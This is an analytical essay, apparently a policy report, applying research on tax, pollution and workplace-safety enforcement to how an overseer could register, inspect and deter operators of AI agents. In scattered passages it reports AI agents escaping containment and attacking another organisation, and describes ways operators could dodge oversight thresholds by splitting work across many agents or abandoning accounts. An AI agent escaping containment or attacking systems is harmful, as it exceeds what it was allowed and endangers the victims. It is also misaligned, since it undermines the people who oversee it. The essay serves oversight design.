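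*Thresholds, Informality, and Partitions of Compliance* (Kanbur and Keen, 2014) puts both features into one model. It starts from an earlier formula by Keen and Mintz, which assumes that every firm complies and none changes size. Suppose taxing a firm costs the tax office $100 and the firm $200 in paperwork, the tax rate is 20%, and a dollar of public revenue is worth $1.20 of private money. The threshold should then be $8,000. A firm of that size pays $1,600 in tax. Moving that money into public hands adds $320 of value, which equals the cost of collecting it ($120 for the office's $100, plus the firm's $200).

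Kanbur and Keen then let people misbehave. Their population has five types:

- those too small to owe anything
- those who shrink to get under the threshold
- ghosts, including people who falsely claim to be under it
- cheats, who declare only part of their income
- large taxpayers who declare everything

A ghost loses a fixed proportion of income by disappearing. The main result is that the government should raise the threshold until no ghosts are left. When the threshold rises slightly, some ghosts shrink and become legal. The government loses no revenue, since neither they nor those who had already shrunk were paying, and the latter can now produce a little more. Cheating is a reason to raise the threshold further, because taxing people who declare only part of their income brings in less.

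As the ghosts disappear, the number of people who pay no tax, or less than they owe, stays the same, but the reasons they don't pay change. *Reducing Informality* (Kanbur and Keen, 2015) concludes that reducing informality, the usual term for activity outside the tax system, may be a great slogan but has little value as a practical objective. The same could be said of coverage. If a registry exempted simple agents that can do very little damage, coverage would fall, but the overseer would have more time for the other agents, and harm might fall too.

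Coverage can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Firms, Informality, and Development* (Ulyssea, 2018) models Brazilian firms that can break the rules either by not registering or by registering and then hiring workers off the books. A policy can reduce one kind of rule-breaking without reducing the other. A technology company could likewise register, appear in the coverage figures, and still run half its agents off the register.

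Two features of AI agents change these threshold results. The tax models count it as waste when a firm shrinks to avoid the rules, but a similar response by an operator of AI agents may be close to what their overseer wants. If registration applied only to agents that can spend more than $1,000 a day, an operator who capped an agent at $999 to avoid registration would also make it less dangerous.

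Operators could evade a threshold by splitting their activity. Dharmapala and colleagues do not allow firms to split up, and Kanbur and Keen rule out dividing a business into several units below the threshold. Those simplifications are reasonable for a factory, but an agent can be copied in seconds, so one operator could run a hundred agents that each spend $999 to stay under a $1,000 threshold. A threshold for agents would have to apply to the combined spending of all the agents a principal runs, which requires the overseer to know who the principal is.

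An exemption can also be partial. Dharmapala and colleagues suggest lighter taxes just above the cut-off, so that fewer firms have a reason to shrink. Wei and Wen (2023) model a system in which smaller firms pay a simple sales tax and larger ones pay a normal profit tax, but firms can also go untaxed by operating in the informal sector. A lower sales tax draws firms out of the informal sector but also tempts larger firms to produce less so that they qualify. An overseer could similarly offer small operators a short registration form, but would have to watch for large operators using it.

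### Inspecting the easiest first

Severity-first and coverage-first both choose targets by group. *Optimal Enforcement Policy and Firms' Emissions and Compliance with Environmental Taxes* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2004) derives a different rule for an environmental agency that has a fixed number of audits and wants to minimise total pollution. Firms choose how much to pollute and how much to report. An audit is more likely to reveal the true emissions of some firms than of others, and the agency knows these differences. The agency commits to its audit policy in advance.

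Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo show that the agency should begin with the firms that are easiest to monitor. How much a firm pollutes depends on the chance that the agency both audits it and proves the violation. Suppose that a 40% chance is enough to cut any firm's pollution to the lowest level the agency can achieve. If audits always prove a violation, the agency needs to audit the firm 40% of the time. If audits work half the time, it needs to audit 80% of the time. If they work less than 40% of the time, even auditing the firm every time won't be enough. Unless the budget covers every useful audit, the agency never audits the hardest firms, and they pollute as much as they like. As the budget grows, the agency extends its audits to harder firms.

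In a version of the model where firms differ in how much they gain from polluting, the agency concentrates on those that gain least, because they comply most readily. For AI, this would mean overseeing careless companies first and professional fraudsters last.

This supports severity-first only in part. Inside agents are generally easier to monitor, but the agency starts with the firms it can influence most per audit, and these may not be the ones doing the most harm. Romanov gives an example of this distinction from income tax audits of self-employed people in Israel. Audits of one group of large, established businesses returned 19.3 units of revenue each, while audits of businesses with the simplest bookkeeping returned 6.1. But the simple audits took about a third of the time, so the returns per day of an inspector's work were nearly equal, at 10.0 for the large businesses and 10.2 for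 the simple ones. An overseer that compared only returns per audit would have wrongly judged the large businesses to be about three times as good a use of inspectors' time.

Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo also find that under moderate audit pressure, firms cut their pollution but continue to report none. Only much heavier pressure makes their reports more honest. If AI companies behave similarly, an overseer could be reducing harm while disclosures remain poor, so it should not judge its inspections by the number of incidents that companies volunteer.

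Their result has two relevant limits. It assumes a fixed set of firms, so no firm can respond to an audit by disappearing, which amounts to setting m to zero in the simple model. It also covers only deliberate violations, whereas the best-known AI incidents of 2026 were mostly accidents from the developer's point of view. A company can be more careful, but it can't simply choose how many of its agents escape the way a factory chooses how much to emit.

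### How well the simple model holds up

Rare catastrophes are the most serious problem for any calculation based on average harm. In the strict market of 1,000 agents, ten of the inside ones might run on a company's most capable model, with a one in a thousand chance each year that they cause a disaster that does 10 million units of harm. That would add 10 to average harm across the market, more than double everything else combined. If one inspector could halve the chance, average harm would fall by 5, about twenty times what the same inspector could save through coverage. If the chance were one in 100,000, the inspector would save only 0.05, far less than through coverage. Nobody can currently estimate such a chance to within a factor of 100, so the result of the calculation depends on the overseer's guess.

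It also gives absurd answers if the overseer adds the catastrophe to h. The average inside agent would then look more harmful than the average outside one, so driving agents out would appear to reduce harm, even though a dangerous agent is still dangerous after it leaves. The overseer should compare the harm the same agent would do inside and outside the boundary, which can be very different from the averages for the two groups.

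A sensible response is to take catastrophic risks out of the calculation and fund their oversight first. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which designs a way for communities to decide how much authority and computing power to give AI agents, similarly limits its method to agents whose effects are reversible and leaves catastrophic cases to a separate safety layer. Reserving money this way would favour severity-first as long as the agents capable of a catastrophe are inside the boundary. If similar agents were also running outside it, the reserved money would have to cover them too.

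Poor measurement of the outside population is a limited problem. The overseer can't calculate n, but can apply the rule using numbers of agents instead, which doesn't require knowing the total. In the lax market there are 700 inside agents, and severity effort improves each by 0.5, for a total of 350. Coverage effort brings in 30 agents and severity effort drives out 20, and oversight makes a difference of 4 to each of those 50, for a total of 200. Severity effort is therefore the better choice, and it would still be better if there were another 5,000 undetected agents, provided these numbers stayed the same.

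The overseer often needs only a rough estimate of k, the harm an outside agent causes. Severity effort is better in the lax market if k is below about 13, and coverage effort is better in the strict market if k is above about 3.4. An overseer whose estimates of k all fall on the same side of the threshold for its market can act without narrowing them down.

An overseer can learn about g and m by experiment. VoxDev, a website on development economics, describes studies in which an extra inspector's visit raised business registration in Brazil by 21–27 percentage points, and random inspections of formal firms in Mexico reduced their formal employment. The Mexican result shows why an overseer should count the agents that leave as well as the violations that inspectors find. *Optimal Tax Administration* (Keen and Slemrod, 2017) shows that a tax office can summarise the whole behavioural response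 to enforcement in one number, the responsiveness of revenue. An AI overseer would want the equivalent for total harm, which is harder to measure because harm isn't recorded the way tax payments are.

Finally, the agents that are easiest to bring in may be the least harmful. Suppose that in the strict market the 3% that respond to coverage effort would cause a harm of only 3 outside, rather than 10. Bringing them in then reduces average harm from 4.40 to 4.37, not 4.16. The average for the remaining outsiders rises to about 10.8 even though none of them has changed, so the overseer might wrongly conclude that the outside was getting worse and put more effort into coverage. Severity effort would be the better choice if it drove nobody out, since it would reduce average harm by 0.07 rather than 0.03.

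The tax evidence is more encouraging. Erard and Ho estimate that the ghosts (people who file no tax return) whom American tax officials could find owed about 82% of the tax that all ghosts owed. People with higher incomes tend to leave more records. The same could be true of a company that has neglected to register its agents, but a criminal who runs an agent to steal money has a strong reason to leave no records, and the overseer would most like to find the criminal's agent.

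## Does targeting the worst risks within reach work?

A severity-first overseer must identify the most dangerous agents within its reach. Regulators of factories, workplaces and taxpayers have done this kind of sorting for decades, and economists have measured the gains. Their studies compare ways of dealing with parties the regulator can already find, so they can help an overseer rank the agents it governs but not decide whether to look for others instead.

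### Scoring by probability and harm

The usual method is risk-based regulation. The regulator estimates how likely each party is to cause harm and how large the harm would be, multiplies the two, and inspects the parties with the highest expected harm first. Suppose one company's agents have a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of damage, and another's have a 40% chance of causing $200,000. The expected damage is $500,000 for the first company and $80,000 for the second, so the regulator starts with the first, even though it will probably find nothing wrong there.

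Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, warn that an agency needs considerable money and expertise to target the worst risks within its reach properly. It may also struggle to explain the results, because people tend to think about how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is.

Many regulators use rough categories instead of exact scores. *A dissolving paradox* (Nyborg and Telle, 2004) describes how Norway's pollution agency sorted every firm with an emissions permit into four classes by how much environmental damage it could do. Among firms that had to file annual reports, the agency inspected those in the top class every 15 months on average and those in the bottom class every 70 months. The agency also took account of behaviour, and when an inspector recommended closer attention, the next visit came about eight months sooner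 than for other firms in the same class.

### How small fines can secure compliance

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington (a different Harrington from the co-author above) tried to explain why American factories seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time, although inspections were infrequent and fines were rare. He showed that a regulator can get more out of small fines if it treats firms according to their records. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested a version of his model with these numbers:

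| | Ordinary group | Watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if caught | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine for violating | 10 | 150 |
| After a failed inspection | Moves to the watched group | Stays |
| After a clean inspection | Stays | 90% chance of returning to the ordinary group |

Suppose complying costs a firm 200 per period. The expected fine in the ordinary group is only 10, so the firm violates until an inspector catches it and moves it to the watched group. The expected fine there is 150, still less than 200, so a firm that thought only about the current period would keep violating.

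But a firm that keeps violating never leaves the watched group. One that complies has a 45% chance each period of passing an inspection and returning to the ordinary group, where violating is cheap again. If the arrangement has a 90% chance of continuing after each period, a watched firm that never complies can expect to pay 1,500 in total. If it complies only while it is in the watched group, it can expect to pay about 877. It would comply there even if complying cost 350 per period, more than twice the expected fine, an effect economists call leverage.

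Leverage depends on the firm having a real chance of leaving the watched group. If a clean inspection gave it only a 10% chance of leaving, complying while in the group would cost about 1,737 in total, and the firm would do better to keep violating and pay the fines.

Even when the scheme works, the firm violates whenever it is in good standing, and with these numbers it complies only about 31% of the time. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that sorting firms into groups gives no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance. A firm that always complies never enters the watched group, so the threat of being put there doesn't affect it. To keep it compliant, the expected fine in the ordinary group must exceed the cost of complying, as it would without groups. An AI overseer might accept partial compliance with paperwork deadlines,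 but not with containment rules for an agent that could cause a catastrophe.

Cason and Gangadharan tried the scheme on 114 students, who each made 61 choices for money. With the numbers above, a perfectly calculating player would never comply in the ordinary group and always comply in the watched one. The students complied 11% of the time in the ordinary group and 63% in the watched one. They responded to the incentives in the direction Harrington predicted, but less strongly.

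### Was there a puzzle to explain?

Nyborg and Telle doubt that firms were as obedient as Harrington supposed. In their Norwegian records, inspections were infrequent, prosecutions were rare, and serious and persistent violations were unusual, as he described. But from 1997 onwards, inspectors found at least one violation in 79% of inspections and major ones in 12%, and the agency considered prosecution after about 3%. Firms often broke rules that carried little punishment, such as requirements for internal procedures, and mostly obeyed those that carried a lot. Ordinary economic theory predicts this even without leverage.

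Nyborg and Telle conclude in the published version of their paper, *Firms’ Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (2006), that surprisingly high compliance is a hypothesis, not an established fact. They found that several theorists cited only Harrington or his sources as evidence for it. In *Regulatory dealing* (1999), Heyes and Rickman accept that compliance is surprisingly high but explain it differently. In their model, an agency tolerates violations in some contexts to get better compliance in others.

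The Norwegian objection weakens Harrington's reason for building the model more than it weakens the method. Norway's agency usually warned a violator first and prosecuted only if the firm ignored the warning, so it also treated firms according to their records. When an inspection led to one of the two most serious recommendations, the firm's next inspection led to one of the two mildest 76% of the time. Some of those firms would have improved anyway, since a firm inspected at its worst will probably be in better shape next time.

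A later experiment, reported in Telle (2012), *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, avoids that problem by using random assignment. In this small trial with the same agency, an audit substantially improved a firm's later compliance. Announcing that audits would become more frequent had no effect, which Telle attributes to the agency's heavy use of warnings. If AI companies respond similarly, an overseer should not expect much from announcing a stricter policy until it has audited a company.

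### Raising the pressure on repeat violators

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a scheme much like Harrington's for air pollution. It classifies plants with serious or repeated violations as high priority violators, which means more inspections, higher fines and fixed deadlines. A plant leaves this status only after resolving every outstanding violation. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes a Texas refinery that entered it in 2011, after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. The next year the refinery had a minor release similar to an earlier one, and the fine was twice as large. It left the status in 2013 after investing twice in pollution control and monitoring.

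Blundell and colleagues used records of 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013 to estimate how burdensome fines, inspections and the status itself are to plants. They simulated a system with no escalation, in which every violator faced the same fines and the status added no burden of its own. If average fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep damage at its original level, the EPA would have to raise average fines by 519%, from $320 to $1,980 per plant per quarter.

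These results come from a model in which Blundell and colleagues could not vary the inspection policy, so they are evidence for escalating fines, and only indirectly for concentrating inspections on the worst plants. The model fits AI accidents better than Harrington's in one respect, because violations can happen by chance and repairs can fail. A high priority violator that had invested in the previous quarter still had a 25% chance of being a high priority violator at the end of the current one.

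In *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, Shimshack and Ward (2018) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion for water pollution. They estimate that a little extra spending on sanctions prevents ten times as many violations when regulators aim it at firms that rarely violate as when they aim it at frequent violators. A threat costs regulators money only when they carry it out. Suppose each fine costs an agency $10,000 in staff and legal time. A promise to fine every violation then costs $5,000 a year for a firm that violates once every two years, and $200,000 a year for a firm that violates 20 times a year. Frequent violators respond more to a tougher threat, but not nearly enough to offset the higher cost.

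Both findings can be right. Blundell and colleagues compare the existing escalation with none, while Shimshack and Ward consider a small change to a system that already punishes frequent violators severely. Blundell and colleagues also find that doubling the fines for high priority violators would reduce pollution damage by only 3.3%.

Shimshack and Ward make two assumptions that fit AI poorly. They count every violation equally, whereas a severity-first overseer cares about how much damage each one does. They also assume that the regulator learns about violations with little effort, because firms report their own discharges. OpenAI could not have reported the July attack until the victim told the company about it.

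### Choosing whom to inspect

In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, extra inspections assigned at random, rather than by the regulator's choice, improved industrial plants' compliance only slightly. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for some plants. The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments.

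When the regulator chose its own targets, it visited half of the plants less than once a year but might make ten visits to each of those it expected to be dirtiest. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that these targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. They also find that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted. So a regulator can do much better than chance without knowing its industry well, though this one had dealt with the plants before.

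The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had assigned some of its workplace inspections at random, so researchers could compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that were not inspected. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. Using machine learning, they estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most.

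Visiting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. This is useful because an overseer can usually estimate how dangerous a company is more easily than how much an inspection would change it. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo's model of polluters shows that, in theory, the two rankings can differ widely. Johnson, Levine and Toffel have since urged OSHA to adopt machine learning, in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). They predict the gains from past data, but employers who learned how OSHA was choosing workplaces to inspect might report fewer injuries without having fewer.

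Tax audits show how much a regulator can gain when harm is concentrated in a small group. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) studied in-person audits by the US tax authority. Auditing someone in the bottom half of the income distribution cost $5,218 on average and brought in about 96 cents per dollar spent. Auditing someone in the top 0.1% cost $15,170 and brought in $6.29 per dollar, so it raised about nineteen times as much money for about three times the cost. Romanov found a different result for Israeli businesses, where the extra time that large audits took cancelled out their higher returns. An overseer should therefore measure both returns and time instead of assuming that big targets yield more for the same effort.

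Boning and colleagues also followed people whom the tax authority audited at random. Over the next 14 years, these people paid additional taxes worth 3.2 times what the first audit raised. After adding this effect and allowing for costs that do not grow with the number of audits, an extra dollar spent on auditing returns slightly more than $5 in the bottom half and nearly $13 between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The ranking stays the same, but audits in the bottom half now look worthwhile instead of slightly wasteful. An AI overseer that judged inspections only by the faults they uncovered could likewise undervalue inspecting a small company that then ran its agents more carefully for years.

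Indonesia created special tax offices, with many more staff per taxpayer, for the roughly 330 largest corporate taxpayers in each region, about 4% of the total. In *Tax Administration versus Tax Rates* (2021), Basri, Felix and colleagues found that revenue from firms moved to these offices more than doubled. They estimate that the improvement was worth as much as raising the top tax rates on all firms by 8 percentage points. Their slides on the study put the increase in payments at 128% on average over six years, relative to similar firms that stayed in ordinary offices. The government did not assign firms at random, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers matched the two groups.

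### What a score can miss

These regulators had useful information before they began. A tax office knows roughly how much people earn, and OSHA has records of past injuries. Critics of scoring point out that such records are least reliable for the parties that most need attention.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* describes work at the University of Pennsylvania on OSHA's practice of choosing workplaces by injury rate. Inspectors who relied on injury rates alone visited many firms that complied fully, and missed firms that under-reported injuries or had dangerous conditions that had not yet caused serious harm. The researchers wanted to add other warning signs, such as financial trouble. Better statistics can help with dishonest reporting if honest and dishonest firms differ in ways an inspector can see. They help less with a new hazard, because there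 are no past injuries to learn from.

Self-reports are a weak substitute for inspections. In Telle's experiment, on-site audits found more violations than firms' self-audits did. Stafford (2008) shows in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* how rewarding firms for reporting their own violations can backfire. In her model, a firm can leave the watched group either by passing an inspection or by disclosing an accidental violation. If disclosure is cheap and usually leads to release, some firms stop spending money on preventing deliberate violations. This happens only within a fairly narrow range of costs, and other firms become more careful. An AI overseer that gave companies credit for reporting escaped agents would have to make sure that a company could not avoid a containment inspection by filing a few minor reports.

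The best reply to these criticisms is to keep some inspections random. Random inspections can find problems that the overseer's score does not predict, and their results show how wrong the score is. Johnson and colleagues could estimate the value of better targeting only because OSHA had chosen some workplaces at random. If random inspections achieve a third as much as targeted ones, as in Gujarat, an overseer that made a tenth of its inspections random would lose only about 7% of the immediate effect it would get from targeting them all.

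### Inspecting those with open books

Inspectors can also end up spending their time where there is the most to inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. For decades it allocated inspections largely according to the material and facilities that countries had declared. Canada, West Germany and Japan had large civilian industries and cooperated, so they received a large share of the inspections. Iraq had declared much less, and it ran a secret weapons programme partly at a site that inspectors were already visiting. The IAEA discovered the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

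The IAEA responded by using more kinds of information and judging each country's nuclear activities as a whole. In 1997 it approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access but binds only the countries that accept it.

An AI overseer that allocated inspections by registered computing power would spend most of its time at a few large companies with good records. That would be easier to defend than the IAEA's old policy, because agents belonging to well-known AI companies broke into other organisations in 2026, whereas Canada was not secretly building a bomb. The Iraqi case is a stronger warning about what an inspector may overlook during a visit. An inspector who checks only the models on a company's list could miss an experimental one running on the same computers.

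Lobbying can distort priorities too. Carrigan and Harrington note that targeting saves money but gives the regulator more discretion, which exposes it to pressure from interest groups. An overseer could resist this pressure by publishing its scoring rule, but companies could then adjust their behaviour to stay just below the cut-off. It could instead publish the factors it considers, keep the exact weights secret, and have an outside auditor check that it applies them consistently.

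### Fairness to those who cooperate

Inspections cost firms money even when nothing is wrong. In Norway, the inspected firm paid the agency's costs, which could reach about €25,000, and lost staff time. A careful chemical plant in the top risk class would therefore pay more often than a careless firm in the bottom one. A similar AI policy would fall most heavily on companies that registered and kept good records, while an anonymous operator would pay nothing.

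Targeting can also make the burden fairer among parties that the regulator can already reach. In the Gujarat data, Duflo and colleagues (2014) found that the costs of regulation fell mainly on extremely polluting plants. Each extra random inspection cost the average plant about half as much as a normal one, because it was less likely to land on an extreme polluter. Spreading inspections evenly would have shifted some of the burden to cleaner plants.

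Indonesia's reform eased a different kind of unfairness. When a tax office watches firms more closely as they grow, it penalizes growth. Basri and colleagues call this an "enforcement tax" in a 2020 version of their paper. The new offices reduced it by making enforcement depend less on a firm's size. An AI overseer could similarly supervise every company above a certain level of capability equally closely, so that gaining customers would not bring a company more inspectors.

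Fairness and efficiency sometimes conflict. Most people would think it fair to punish a frequent violator more harshly, but Shimshack and Ward's results suggest that a regulator would prevent more violations by shifting some of that effort to firms that rarely violate. It also seems fair to inspect a dangerous company more often than a harmless one, even if the dangerous company cooperates, because it exposes other people to more risk. But it would be unfair and unwise to inspect a company more often because it was honest about its accidents. An overseer could avoid this by giving more weight to incidents that victims report first than to those the company reports itself.

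### What an AI overseer could score

The size of the possible harm is the easier half of the score to estimate. An overseer can ask how well a company's models perform on hacking tests, how many agents it can run at once, what money and systems they can reach, and whether its test environments connect to the internet. The EU's AI Office could use its existing powers to collect much of this information from the developers of the most powerful models.

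Probability is harder to measure, but an overseer could measure part of it with drills. A company would agree in advance to let the overseer release a harmless test agent from a supposedly closed environment at an unannounced time. The overseer would then record how long staff took to notice and stop it, so the result would not depend on the company's own account of its safety. OpenAI would have done badly on such a test in July, when it did not notice its agents attacking Hugging Face.

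Counting past incidents is less reliable. A company that has acknowledged no escapes might have better containment than OpenAI, or might not have looked. Comparing how many incidents each company reported with how many outsiders discovered would be more informative. Suppose one company reports 30 escapes and outsiders discover two more, while another reports three and outsiders discover five. The second has fewer known incidents, but it missed most of them, so the overseer should probably visit it first.

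An overseer can't sensibly calculate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. The workplace injuries OSHA tracks are common enough to train a statistical model, but there is no such record of AI agents disabling power grids. The overseer could instead classify companies, as Norway does, by the worst damage they could do, without estimating the odds. Every developer whose models passed a certain hacking test would go into the top class, whatever its safety record.

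Scores for AI companies would also go out of date quickly. A factory's equipment may change little in 15 months, the average interval between inspections in Norway's top class, but an AI company can introduce a much more capable model in that time. The overseer should update a company's score when it begins training or testing a new model, as well as on a fixed schedule.

Ranking helps more when a regulator has more companies to oversee. The AI Office has roughly one member of staff for each provider that received its first formal requests, so it could examine them all in some depth and would gain little from an elaborate ranking. A national regulator responsible for thousands of businesses that use agents would gain much more, because it could never visit them all.

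An overseer cannot score an agent it has not found. Harrington's scheme also needs parties who keep the same identity from one inspection to the next. A bank that enters the watched group is still the same bank a year later and has a reason to earn its way out, but an anonymous operator can abandon the account and open another.

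## Who can be deterred, and does the effect spread?

Most companies that run AI agents will never be inspected, however well an overseer chooses its targets. The overseer can still influence them if they expect to lose more than they gain by breaking the rules. Penalizing one company may change what others expect. If that effect spreads far enough, a severity-first overseer improves the conduct of agents it has never examined. If the effect also extends beyond the enforcement boundary, the overseer may influence some agents it cannot find.

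### Becker's condition

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a choice between a gain and a risk. Blundell (2019), in *When Threats Become Credible*, summarises the theory in one condition: the expected punishment must exceed the expected benefit. A threat therefore works when

p × s > b

where p is the probability of a sanction, s is its size and b is the violator's gain. Suppose a company would save $2 million by skipping a containment test, and the penalty is $10 million. The company will run the test if it thinks it has more than a 20% chance of paying.

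For an outsider, p is usually tiny because several steps all have to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 50% chance of detecting a fraudster's agent, a 5% chance of then tracing it to the fraudster, and a 30% chance of having enough authority to collect a fine. Multiplying these gives a p of 0.75%. To deter a fraud worth $10,000, the fine would have to exceed $1.3 million, which the fraudster probably doesn't have. Prison can deter people who have no money, but the overseer would still have to find them.

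Companies choose how much to spend on preventing accidents. If better containment costs $3 million a year and prevents eight escapes, it pays for itself when each escape would cost the company more than $375,000. On the narrowest count of violations, California's penalties against OpenAI would come to only $5,000 per escape, far too little to justify that spending.

In the formula, certainty and severity are interchangeable. A 10% chance of losing $1 million and a 20% chance of losing $500,000 both cost $100,000 on average. Earnhart and Friesen (2014) explain in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* that the two threats are equally strong deterrents only for managers who are indifferent to risk. Managers who dislike risk respond more to a larger penalty, and those who enjoy it respond more to a higher chance of paying.

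### Fining a principal and blocking an agent

A principal can weigh these amounts and change its behavior, but an agent's response to a threat depends entirely on its training and instructions. A bank could instruct its trading agent to treat a possible $1 million fine as a cost, which might make the agent trade more cautiously, but a fraudster can leave that instruction out.

Deterring a principal also affects every agent the principal runs. If a company with 1,000 agents tightens their permissions after a fine, the overseer has changed the behaviour of all 1,000 with one case.

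An overseer can't fine an agent that has no principal, but it can block the agent, for example by persuading a cloud company to close its account. Some of these agents hold their own money, and an overseer might get an exchange to freeze it. A freeze only stops that one agent from spending, whereas a fine can also deter thousands of people who never pay one, because they think they might be fined. If the agent has copies with other wallets, the overseer has to find and freeze those too.

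Someone could build an agent that protects its wallet by avoiding whatever led other agents to lose theirs. That agent would respond to penalties much as Becker's criminal does. But an overseer couldn't count on this, because another builder could just as easily make an agent that ignores the risk.

### Why concentrating enforcement can work better

Enforcement spread across everyone may be too weak to deter anyone. Lando and Shavell (2002), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, give the example of taxpayers who can each gain $100 by claiming a false deduction, with a penalty of $1,000. If the tax office has enough staff to audit 6% of them, the expected penalty is $60, and everyone cheats. Suppose the office instead announces that it will audit only the half whose surnames begin with A to M. It can then audit 12% of that group, which raises their expected penalty to $120,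 and they stop cheating. The other half cheat as before.

This argument differs from the one for targeting the worst risks. People in the first half of the alphabet are no more dishonest than those in the second, so the office gains only by making its threat large enough to influence some people.

More generally, Lando and Shavell show that there is often a level of enforcement at which each officer achieves the most. If that level is a 30% chance of a sanction, but the overseer has only enough staff for 12% across the whole population, it should apply the 30% rate to two-fifths of the population and ignore the rest.

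Spreading effort evenly sometimes deters more people than concentrating it. If taxpayers' gains from cheating were spread evenly between nothing and $100, the uniform $60 threat would deter the 60% who had less than $60 to gain, while auditing half the alphabet would deter only 50%. An overseer should therefore spread its effort when many principals have little to gain from a violation, and concentrate it when most have a lot to gain.

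The argument also holds only if people know which group the office is watching and can't easily leave it. Few people would change their surname to avoid an audit, but an announced crackdown on people who run agents at home might achieve little, because they can disappear more easily than a bank can. Finally, the argument requires a limited number of officers. If the overseer could keep hiring at the same cost per officer, any rate worth applying to one group would be worth applying to all.

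### One group at a time

In Lando and Shavell's example, half the population keeps cheating indefinitely. Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy, proposed a way to reach that half, which he called dynamic concentration. The enforcer concentrates on one group until its members comply, then uses the freed effort to threaten the next group as well.

Suppose 100 companies each save $1 million a quarter by ignoring a containment rule. The penalty is $3 million, and the overseer can see who is violating but has only enough lawyers for 20 cases a quarter. If it picks its cases at random, each violator's chance of a penalty depends on how many others are violating:

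| Companies complying | Companies violating | Chance of a penalty for each violator | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | $0.60 million |
| 20 | 80 | 25% | $0.75 million |
| 40 | 60 | 33% | $1.00 million |
| 60 | 40 | 50% | $1.50 million |

At the start, violating is worth the risk even though the overseer can impose 20 penalties a quarter. The overseer then names 20 companies and promises to prosecute them before anyone else. Each now faces a certain $3 million penalty if it violates, so all 20 comply, and the lawyers are free to threaten another 20. After three rounds, only 40 companies are still violating. Their expected penalty is now above $1 million, so they comply without the overseer having to name them. The same lawyers can then keep all 100 companies compliant without fining any of them, as long as only a few relapse at once.

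In 2021, Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang worked with a district of Lima, Peru, to test a closely related method on late property taxes (*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, 2024). They randomly divided 13,432 late payers into two groups. The district treated one group as usual, notifying everyone at once, sending legal warnings to most and eventually seizing money from some bank accounts. In the other group, it put 400 people at a time at the front of the queue and promised to seize their money unless they paid, on average within six weeks. When some of them paid, others took their places.

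The district made 533 seizures under the new method and 531 under the old one. Over five months, it collected 9.2% more from the group under the new method, or about 7.5% more after Kapon and colleagues corrected for a few very large payments. It also sent that group about a third as many notices and warnings.

People responded only partly as the theory predicts. Those at the front of the queue paid much faster, but those second in line paid at about the usual speed, and people with no priority paid slightly more slowly. Legal warnings worked about as well as a place at the front, even though the district enforced them only weakly. Many people also took weeks to pay, so the district had to keep its threat on a small group for longer than it would in theory. AI companies might need months to rebuild a test environment, so an overseer that waited for each group to finish could take years to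 reach the last one.

The order matters too. Kapon and colleagues ranked people by how much they were likely to pay relative to how likely the district was to need a seizure. In their simulations, ranking people only by how much they owed, which is closer to severity-first, raised the gain in revenue from 10.8% to 12.3% but increased seizures from 547 to 595. An overseer with no spare lawyers might do better to start with companies that are likely to comply quickly.

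Evidence from criminal justice is less encouraging. Kleiman saw promise in HOPE, a probation programme that answers each violation with a quick and modest punishment. CrimeSolutions, a US government site that reviews such programmes, describes a randomised trial in four American counties. People on HOPE averaged 0.50 new convictions, compared with 0.3 for people on ordinary probation. The trial tested quick punishment but did not test his practice of moving from one group to the next, so it counts against only part of Kleiman's approach.

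A severity-first overseer could also choose which companies to pursue first based on their conduct. Lemos and Stein (2010) propose concentrating on the worst violations, so that every violator has a reason not to be among the worst. They call the result a "cascaded retreat". For example, an overseer could promise to prosecute the three companies with the most escaped agents each year. A company near the top would improve to get below its rivals, which would then have to improve too. The ranking would have to be based on victims' reports, since a company could otherwise improve its position by not looking for escapes.

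### How far a penalty spreads

The clearest evidence that penalizing one firm affects others comes from American paper mills. Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, followed 251 large mills in 28 states through 14 years of monthly pollution reports. States issued only 39 relevant fines in that time, averaging about $32,700. In the year after a state fined one mill, the others in that state cut their discharges of two common pollutants by about 6% and 8%. In a state with nine mills of equal size, roughly the average number, a 6% cut at the other eight removes about half of what one mill normally discharges.

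In a typical month only about 1% of these mills violated their limits, and average discharges were less than 40% of the permitted amount. The mills still had a reason to cut further, because discharges vary with the weather and with the microbes that treat the waste, so even a careful mill can exceed its limit by accident. When a fine seems more likely, a mill widens its margin of safety. An AI company with good containment could respond to a rival's fine in the same way, since it too can have an accident.

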